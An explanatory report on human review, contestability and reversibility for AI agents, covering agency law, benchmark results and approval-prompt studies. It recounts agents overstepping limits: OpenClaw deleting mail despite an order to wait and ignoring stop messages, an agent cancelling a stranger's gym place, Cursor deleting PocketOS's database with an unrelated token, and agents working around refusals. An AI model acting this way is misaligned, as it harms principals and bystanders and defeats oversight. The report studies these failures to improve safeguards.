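# Human review and contestability before AI agents take irreversible actions

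## AI agents, their principals and the people they affect

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by calling tools that can change things in the world. It can delete files, send messages, pay invoices or decide an insurance claim. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some of what agents do is irreversible, meaning the principal cannot restore the earlier state, and this makes two old questions about delegated power, human review and contestability, more urgent. Human review concerns who examines an action, with what evidence, and with what power to stop or change it. Contestability is the practical ability of a principal, or anyone else the action affects, to challenge it and obtain a decision and a remedy. Lawyers have long worked on both questions for government decisions about people. Software engineers have taken them up more recently,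 mostly through permissions and approval prompts.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer adds ordinary software, often called a harness, that turns some of this text into actions. The principal writes an instruction, such as to tidy an inbox, and the harness passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model then generates either a message to the principal or a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names one tool and gives the details of the request, such as a search for the twenty newest messages. The harness sends the request to the mail server, which carries it out. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next call. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

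An agent's action takes effect when the harness executes a call, a moment after the model generates it. Before the call is executed, a rule, a second model or a person can hold it back. A checkpoint is a point where execution stops until one of them lets it continue. An agent has a checkpoint only if somebody has built it in and switched it on.

How much an agent can do depends on its tools. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, published the tool list of his own copy of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It had tools for reading and overwriting files, searching the web and controlling a browser, and one named "exec" that runs commands on the computer. An agent with "exec" can delete mail without a special tool for it, because the model can write a command that does so.

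### Principals, developers and affected persons

The terms "agent" and "principal" come from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the American Law Institute's restatement of that law, which describes a principal, an agent who acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the third parties with whom the agent deals. They adopt the law's list of what goes wrong between these parties, such as an agent exceeding its authority or acting against its principal's interests, but not all of its remedies. Because an AI agent is software, they look to engineering instead of the incentives and penalties that can discipline a human agent. They focus above all on the interfaces (APIs) through which one program sends requests to another.

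Agency law has no obvious role for the developer, the company or person that builds the model or the harness. An agent often has several developers, since one firm's harness can run on another firm's model. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers have a persistent and largely hidden influence over what an agent does, even while it acts in the user's name. For example, the developer chooses the harness's default settings, and many principals never look at them.

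An affected person is anyone whose interests an agent's action helps or harms, including the principal. This group is wider than the third parties of agency law, who deal with the agent. It includes a person whose claim an insurer's agent refuses, and someone who loses a place in a queue to an agent they have never heard of.

The rest of this report distinguishes an agent's ability from its authority. Its ability is the range of actions that its tools and passwords let it carry out, and its authority is the range that its principal has permitted. In conventional software the two nearly match, because an administrator gives each type of user a list of permitted operations and the system refuses the rest. Principals give AI agents their authority largely in ordinary language, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), and such language is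 ambiguous. It also restrains an agent only through the model's interpretation of it, because the harness will execute unauthorised calls unless its own settings block them.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw to sort her e-mail. She had tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it made suggestions and waited for her answer. She then had it work on her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

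The agent began deleting messages. Willison describes a screenshot Yue posted of it running one command after another, including one with a note about a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent did not stop. She ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes by hand.

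She attributed the failure to a step called compaction. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which holds both the conversation and the e-mails that the agent reads. When the window fills, the harness condenses the older text. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the process to the lossy compression of a photograph. The toy inbox had caused no trouble, but the real one was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait in the process.

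This is Yue's own diagnosis. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* she acknowledges that she may have missed one. The extent of the loss is also uncertain. Press accounts describe the loss of an entire inbox, but the command in the screenshot excluded recent mail, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete messages.

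In any of these versions, Yue's order to wait was only part of the text the model was working from, though she had taken it for a limit. OpenClaw's harness does offer limits. It can block all commands, allow only those on an approved list, or allow everything, and a separate setting can make it ask a person for approval each time. These settings are kept outside the model's text, so compaction cannot erase them. But according to OpenClaw's security guide, the default for a single trusted user is to run commands on the host without any approval prompt, which the guide describes as a deliberate choice about user experience. If Yue's copy used that default, her instruction was the only safeguard against the model sending commands to the mail server without her approval.

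When Yue asked the agent what had happened, it generated an apology that included the words "I violated it", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It also wrote her rule into a memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, so the rule is less likely to vanish, but this repeats the mistake in a milder form because the model still has to read and follow the text. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" message. If they were right, sending that word alone would have stopped the agent when her longer, more emphatic messages did not.

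Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which is generous to the developers. Ahmed (2026) notes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the first thing OpenClaw's website offers is to clear the user's inbox. The developers had decided that the harness would not normally ask first. Yue is an expert and tested the product on a small scale before using it in earnest, but she still did not find out that nothing enforced her order.

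### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues released AuthorizationBench in October 2026 to measure how often agents exceed their authority, which a single inbox cannot show. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its principal's instruction. For each, they wrote an "authorization contract" that set out the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions outside the authority granted. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent to turn these cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare.

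The agents worked in a simulated environment where the unauthorised action was technically possible, but there was also an authorised way to finish. One built-in pressure resembled Yue's case, with a large amount of ordinary material obscuring an early detail about the limits of the agent's authority. A simulated principal was available throughout. It answered when the agent asked and refused any proposal outside the contract, but never volunteered a warning.

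Four models were each tested at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the runs, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with a human judge 97 times about whether the agent had overstepped.

Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents that completed the task overstepped about as often as agents overall, in 19.1% of runs. The rate varied with the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and in 18.9% in the third.

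Zhang and colleagues read too much into the overall figure when they describe it as one delegated task in five. They built every task from a known kind of failure and added a source of pressure, which should push the rate above that of everyday use. But they counted only the unauthorised actions that the contract named beforehand, so other oversteps went unrecorded. Runs also lasted about five minutes at most, too short to show problems that build up over days. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

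More reasoning made no difference overall, with agents taking the forbidden action 19.3% of the time at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more effort, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got worse. The agents also were not reliably more careful when more was at stake. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, such as a loss of money or data, they took it 17.9% of the time with harm and 20.8% without, a gap that chance could explain. These results give principals little reason to expect special restraint from a model before a destructive step.

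In the result most relevant to human review, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the principal before completing the task, against 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't show that asking reduced overstepping, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. They may have asked most in tasks where the boundary was easy to see and they would have overstepped less anyway. The comparison accounts for differences in model, harness, effort and field, but these adjustments don't rule this out. The simulated principal was also easier to consult than a real one, because it was always available, knew exactly what it wanted and never tired of questions.

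Agents that overstep often ask too late, which weakens the case for relying on them to ask. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the principal a question, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action, when the principal could no longer prevent that action.

### Harm to other people

Yue had deployed the agent that harmed her. In a case the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in August 2026, an agent harmed a stranger instead. A man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book gym classes for him, and he was fourth on the waiting list for one of them. The agent cancelled the place of the person who was first on the list, to test what the gym's booking system would accept. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that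 the system checked a user's identity before they could book a class or join a waiting list, but not before a cancellation.

Whether Andrew invited this is disputed. He did ask whether the agent could move him to the top of the list. In the passage Schneier quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild*, Andrew's question comes before the news of the cancellation, while The Next Web stresses that the agent had already made the cancellation by then. Either way, he had not explicitly approved it, as the Australian Signals Directorate observed in a public notice the day after the broadcast report (ASD, 2026). The episode also casts some doubt on the hope that Desai and Riedl place in interfaces. An API restrains an agent only as well as the checks its owner has written, and this API's owner had left one out.

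Apparently nobody told the person who lost the place. It is also unclear who would be held responsible for the loss, since the software cannot be liable and the user, the two developers and the operator of the booking system can each blame another. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California whom Ahmed quotes, calls the corporate version of this "accountability laundering".

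Harm to an agent's own principal and harm to other people call for different safeguards, because a principal's consent covers only the principal's own losses. Yue had chosen the agent, could watch it work and could have tightened its settings. She needed an enforced limit and a working stop command, and a checkpoint requiring her approval would have met most of that need. The gym customer had not chosen the agent and could not see what it was doing. An approval prompt would have helped the customer only if Andrew had answered no. If he had answered yes, the agent would have acted within its authority and the customer would have been just as badly off.

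American constitutional law addresses this second problem when the government makes the decision. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. The basic procedural elements are notice of the proposed action and its grounds, an opportunity to be heard, and a neutral decision-maker. What further process a person is due, and when, depends on three factors that courts weigh under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). These clauses bind governments, so neither Andrew nor the gym owed the customer a hearing under them, but all three elements were missing. The customer received no notice and had no opportunity to object, and the agent that made the decision was working for someone who wanted the same place.

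## What makes an action irreversible

Whether an action is irreversible depends on the principal's access and records as well as on the action itself. For example, Andrew's agent could cancel a stranger's place at the gym but could not restore it. The gym's staff probably could have restored it, since they ran the booking system.

### Restoration, compensation and severity

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, such as a version history or a copy saved before the action. The principal must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No one outside the principal's control must have seen, received or acted on the change. An action can meet one requirement and fail the others. For example, an audit log may contain a complete record of what an agent sent to a competitor,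 but the principal can't use it to get the information back.

Their experiments also suggest that reversibility depends on what other people have changed since the action. In one set, a second writer changed a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring a saved copy of the original removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A more selective method, which removed only the agent's edit, kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. The same problem occurred in a database, where removing a table the agent had created restored the exact earlier state but erased a row somebody had added since. Even a perfect backup becomes less useful as other people build on the change, so an action that is easy to undo after a minute may be hard to undo a week later.

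Compensation is a weaker remedy than restoration because it leaves a difference, though one that has a known limit and that the principal is willing to accept. If an agent cancels a flight by mistake and rebooks it, the passenger still gets to fly, but with a new reservation number and possibly a fee. Refunds are the most familiar form of compensation, but an available refund doesn't always make an action compensable, since the customer may have lost more than the price. The principal's willingness to accept the difference is also weak evidence that an action is compensable when someone else bears that difference.

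Neither reversibility nor compensability measures how bad a mistake is. Deleting the only copy of an old lunch menu is irreversible but trivial. If an agent orders the wrong machinery, the order is compensable if it can be cancelled for a fee agreed in advance, but that fee could still bankrupt the buyer. A safeguard based only on reversibility would block the deletion and might allow the order.

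### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes according to what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
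| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to a state the principal accepts, at a limited cost | Creating a database table whose removal leaves an empty internal table behind |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Revoking a colleague's access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a confidential document to an outsider |

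A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. An organisation can lower a call to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but only if the system confirms before the call that the copy exists. This never works for a disclosure, because the recipient still knows the information after the earlier state is restored.

An action's reversibility class depends on the circumstances of the call, and the tool's name is a poor guide to it. Overwriting a value in a database is R4 by default, because the change is already committed when the tool returns and the database's rollback command can't undo it. The researchers could restore the old value if they had saved it beforehand. Reopening a closed browser tab restored the unsaved text of a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored an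 unsaved draft in a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 in R4, the class for irreversible actions. If their labels are right, most of the tools that change something do so irreversibly.

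But these labels are drafts that the pair wrote with AI assistance, and their own check gives little reason to trust them. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, in 139 cases by approving, in batches, a rating that an AI system had proposed. Even with this help, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Disagreement was worst for R1, the class in which an agent may act first and notify the principal afterwards. The sample included all 31 tools with that label, and only one kept it. Many of the differences concerned whether an outsider might notice the change and who would carry out the recovery, so two careful people could read the same three requirements and still disagree.

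Using the classes also did not reduce interruptions. The researchers examined 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often various policies would have requested approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, a guard based on the classes would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. The likely reason is that the guard lets R0 and R1 calls through, and few of the calls that change something qualify as R1. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

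The guard did better against attacks, in which text planted in what the agent reads tries to take control of the agent. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular call. The guard would have stopped all 29, while the crude rule would have stopped 18. But all 11 extra catches came from treating a web page visit as a possible data leak, and they disappeared when the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading.

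### Searching for a way back

A fixed label cannot reflect the state of the system when a call is made. The program in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead pauses each call that would change something and looks for an inverse sequence, a series of further calls that would undo it.

The search uses a list, written by hand for each field of work, of how to reverse each tool's effects. It also uses a description of the current state, which the program rebuilds at every turn from the database and the calls already executed. If the agent proposes several calls, the program works backwards from the last, looking up a reversing step for each and checking that the step's conditions currently hold. For example, a change that can be undone only while a booking is open counts as reversible only if the booking is open now.

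Each reversing step gets a score between 0 and 1. For an exact inverse, the score is the list-writer's confidence in the entry. For a compensating step, the program multiplies that confidence by one minus a loss weight, which represents costs such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A step scores 0 if it uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, such as an e-mail. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step, so three steps scoring 1, 0.99 and 0 give 0, whereas an average would give a misleading 0.66. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the program blocks any call that has no complete sequence or scores below 0.80.

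The program was tested with six fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but the two strongest got worse. Most models also got worse in retail, where the program most often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are often what the customer wants.

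Even the airline gains may not come from the search at all. Kang and colleagues also ran a version that recognised only exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full program. With weak agents that often make the wrong change, refusing almost everything may be enough to raise the score. The task score does not measure prevented harm, and nobody checked whether the blocked calls were harmful or unauthorised. The program does give a reason for each refusal that a person can inspect. But whether that reason is correct depends on the handwritten list, and the program never runs the inverse sequence to see whether it works.

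### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's main database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a password or key failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

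The agent needed a credential to do so, and it found a token, a long-lived key for Railway's API, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system accepted it and deleted the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Crane maintains that Railway offered no way to limit a token. But in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path led to a token with full access. By his description, a token restricted to the staging environment should not have been able to access the live database. He doesn't describe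 a token limited to managing domains, which is what Crane believed he had.

The volume's ordinary backups disappeared with it. Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. At least one other customer had already used the same call to delete the wrong volume on 13 April, as antjanlaban (2026) recounts in *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's forum. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

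PocketOS got its data back, although reports differ. When Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, his company was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, which matches the situation before the recovery. Abdelwahab, writing a few days later, states that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane confirmed the recovery, posting on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive had got the data restored within 30 minutes of stepping in.

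Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Because of those copies, the deletion belongs in R3. A full record existed, but PocketOS, as the principal, was in a precarious position because it did not know about the record and could not use it without Railway's staff. The employee who answered the customer on 13 April did not mention any disaster backups, and the thread ends without a recovery.

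Recovering the database on Sunday also did not undo everything that had followed its loss. On Saturday, customers had arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping the firms, which had not chosen to use the agent, rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that deletions through the API are now "soft" for 48 hours: the system marks the volume as deleted but doesn't erase it until then. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. The delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, since Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes. According to an automated reply to a customer in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), nobody can shorten the 48 hours, including Railway's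 staff. This matters because an agent that could waive the delay might do so as one more step in its task.

The delay protects data only when someone deletes the volume that holds it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's forum, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. According to the reply, Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion, but this volume was intact and only its contents were gone. The delay also helps only if the restore procedure works. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another customer accidentally deleted a volume and failed to recover its data, even though the command to re-attach it reported success.

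### The value of waiting

A person who acts irreversibly under uncertainty gives up what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed the idea in 1974, and Arrow and Fisher applied it to the development of wild land. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) relates it to later work on business investment, where a firm may do better to wait if it cannot recover its outlay and its uncertainty will be resolved with time.

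Suppose an agent is about to delete an old archive. Deleting it saves storage worth 10, but there is a 10% chance that the principal will need the archive later, and not having it would then mean a loss of 60. On average, deleting now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4. Keeping the archive for good is worth nothing, so a simple comparison favours deletion.

Now suppose the principal can wait and learn whether they need the archive, but loses 1 by waiting. Nine times out of ten they don't need it, so they delete it and gain 10. The tenth time they keep it and gain nothing. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, twice as much as deleting now. Waiting helps only in the one case in ten where deletion would have left the principal 50 worse off, so the information is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 before subtracting the 1 lost by waiting.

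The same calculation shows when the agent shouldn't wait. If the chance of needing the archive is 2%, the information is worth 0.02 × 50 = 1, which only just offsets the loss from waiting. Below 2%, the agent should delete at once, even though the deletion is irreversible. A soft delete can be better than either waiting or deleting permanently. The agent deletes immediately, the principal restores the archive in the one case in ten where they need it, and the average result is 9, or slightly less because the storage stays occupied for longer. This works only if the principal discovers the need before the 48 hours are up.

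The argument also depends on learning something during the wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. If no information arrives, waiting just lowers the value of deleting by 1, to 3. An approval prompt is this kind of wait when the person answering it knows no more than the agent and cannot find out more.

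The calculation changes again if someone else bears the loss. If the archive belongs to the principal but only a former customer would need it, deleting now is worth 10 to the principal, and waiting is worth at most 9. The principal has no selfish reason to wait, although the delay is worth as much as before to the two of them together. Option value explains why careful principals should want a pause before an agent destroys data when they would bear the loss themselves. When the loss would fall on other people, a pause is still worthwhile overall, but something other than option value has to make the principal provide it.

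### An e-mail, a payment and an eviction

An e-mail that an agent sends to a customer is irreversible because the customer may have read it, even though the principal has a complete record of it and some systems let the sender delete it from the recipient's mailbox. A correction can limit the damage but cannot make the customer forget what the message said. The "undo" button in many mail programs only holds the message back for a few seconds before it goes out. Treating every sent e-mail as irreversible is right for a leaked contract but awkward for ordinary work. Under the default policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest, an agent should never take an R4 action on its own, so it could not confirm a lunch appointment without asking. Because the definition puts the contract and the lunch in the same class, a review policy also has to consider severity.

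An instant payment is harder to classify. The money typically reaches the recipient within seconds and the payer cannot take it back alone, so exact restoration fails, but a prompt refund would leave the payer almost no worse off. The payment is compensable if the recipient is a regular supplier whose contract provides for refunds, but it may be irreversible in practice if the recipient is a fraudster who moves the money on at once. Because the tool and the amount can be identical in both cases, a rule that classifies payments by the tool call alone will misclassify one of them. If the rule's author had suppliers in mind, it will tend to misclassify the fraud.

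A definition of reversibility that considers only whether an organisation can undo its own action misses lasting harm to the people affected. Suppose an agent working for a public agency wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit. The tenant falls behind with the rent, and the landlord evicts them and lets the flat to someone else. Three months later, the agency discovers the mistake and pays everything it owes. In the agency's accounts, this looks like a near-perfect recovery, because the agency had a record of the earlier entitlement, could reinstate it without help and has repaid the full amount. But the tenant has still lost their home, which the repayment cannot restore.

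The action counts as irreversible under the requirement that no outsider has acted on the change, because the landlord did act on it. But whoever classifies the action will see this only if they look beyond the agency's own system to what happened to the tenant. "The earlier state" has to include the position of every affected person. Otherwise a principal can make its agent's actions look reversible by counting only the records it controls.

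The eviction also shows that an action can become irreversible some time after it is taken. When the agent stopped the benefit, a payment would have put everything right, and it would still have done so a week later if the rent was not yet due. The agency could have corrected its mistake at any point until the tenant lost the flat, but only if it learned of the mistake in time, and the tenant was the person most likely to notice it.

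## Human review and how often it catches a dangerous action

Requiring an official to approve every decision to stop a benefit might have prevented the housing agency's mistake and kept the tenant in the flat. The official might well have found the error by checking the agent's reasons against the tenant's file, but probably would have missed it if they were signing forty decisions in one morning. The agency's records would look the same in both cases.

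### What a review needs

Approving or rejecting a proposed action counts as a review only if the person examined the action first. Software often records only the decision, so an organisation that counts approvals can easily mistake them for reviews.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation and of what intervening would do. They also need self-control, which includes staying attentive, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting.

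To meet the demand for knowledge, someone checking an AI agent needs evidence of what the call will do and what the principal has authorised, the competence to understand both, and time to look. The four conditions don't require it, but the evidence should also come from a source other than the agent, because a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any call.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, decides in the user's place whether a tool call may run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's other text, which might include a false claim that the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic's engineers left both in, the classifier did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users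 had authorised.

Removing this material can also remove facts needed to judge the action. If the agent is about to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a query from one it made up. A person who sees only the command has the same difficulty. Hiding the agent's explanation protects a reviewer from a bad argument, but the reviewer still needs the facts from another source, such as the list of running jobs.

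Refusing a single call may also fail to stop an action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents will often try another way to finish a task, which is useful if the user objected to the method but worrying if the user objected to the result. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users rule out whole approaches, such as anything that requires a password, as well as single commands.

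### A command the user cannot read

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to tidy her firm's invoices, then sees a prompt to allow "python3 setup.py". This command, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, but the prompt shows none of that code. The command is short and looks routine, so she clicks yes.

The person asked to approve the command could have stopped it and may have had all afternoon to think about it. But she did not review it, because she would have given the same answer whether the script sorted invoices or erased them. Nothing she was shown distinguished the two. Rejecting the command would not have been a review either. Refusing every command one can't read may be a sensible rule, but it blocks useful scripts along with harmful ones.

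A programmer who saw only this prompt would do no better, but one who also opened the file might. The bookkeeper could review the action well if she could see in the prompt that it would permanently delete 214 invoices from last year and that no copy existed. She knows better than a programmer whether the firm still needs them. How well she can review the action therefore depends partly on how the prompt presents the evidence.

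Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. Fuller displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, mostly accompany file edits and plans.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, a user approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear, and in 80, a user let the agent act without prompts. A few reports fall into both groups. Because all 290 reports involve harm, they can't show how often an unclear prompt leads to it.

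Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should tell the user whether an action can be rolled back, and how. If correct, this information would help the bookkeeper far more than the command does. Accuracy may be hard to ensure, since Waghmare and Sufi confirmed only about half of their own reversibility labels when they checked them.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Reviewers may fail to use even readable evidence because of approval fatigue or automation bias. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in as requests accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, even against other evidence, and it can affect a reviewer's first decision. Agents encourage both because they request approval often and most of the actions they propose are harmless.

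Of the 107 survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast assistant if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had three hours left before a deadline and planned to read nothing.

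Salerno and colleagues therefore warn about software that uses past approvals to predict what a user will allow. If the user approved those requests because they were tired or rushed, the software will treat those approvals as lasting permission.

Figures from real use fit the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

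The 97% figure alone doesn't show that users aren't reading. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Users who turn off approval prompts may still oversee the agent. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study of how users change with experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupted more during complex tasks.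 Watching works for mistakes that unfold slowly, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which a single request deleted.

### Anthropic's experiment with a substituted command

Measuring how often people catch a dangerous command requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic ran an experiment that met this requirement and published it in August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

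A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so an approval did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

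The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. The remaining figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
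| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

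Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the command was random, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because even testers who saw the command early approved it about five times in six.

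Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were also working outside their own projects, with nothing of their own at risk, and some may have assumed, correctly, that no action in a test environment could do any harm. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably review actions more carefully, and 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. But developers at work are also more rushed than paid testers, and nobody is evaluating how they answer prompts. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

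A catch rate also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every call would score 100% on this test. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, but in its earlier engineering post it reported that the classifier had wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 calls by its employees' agents.

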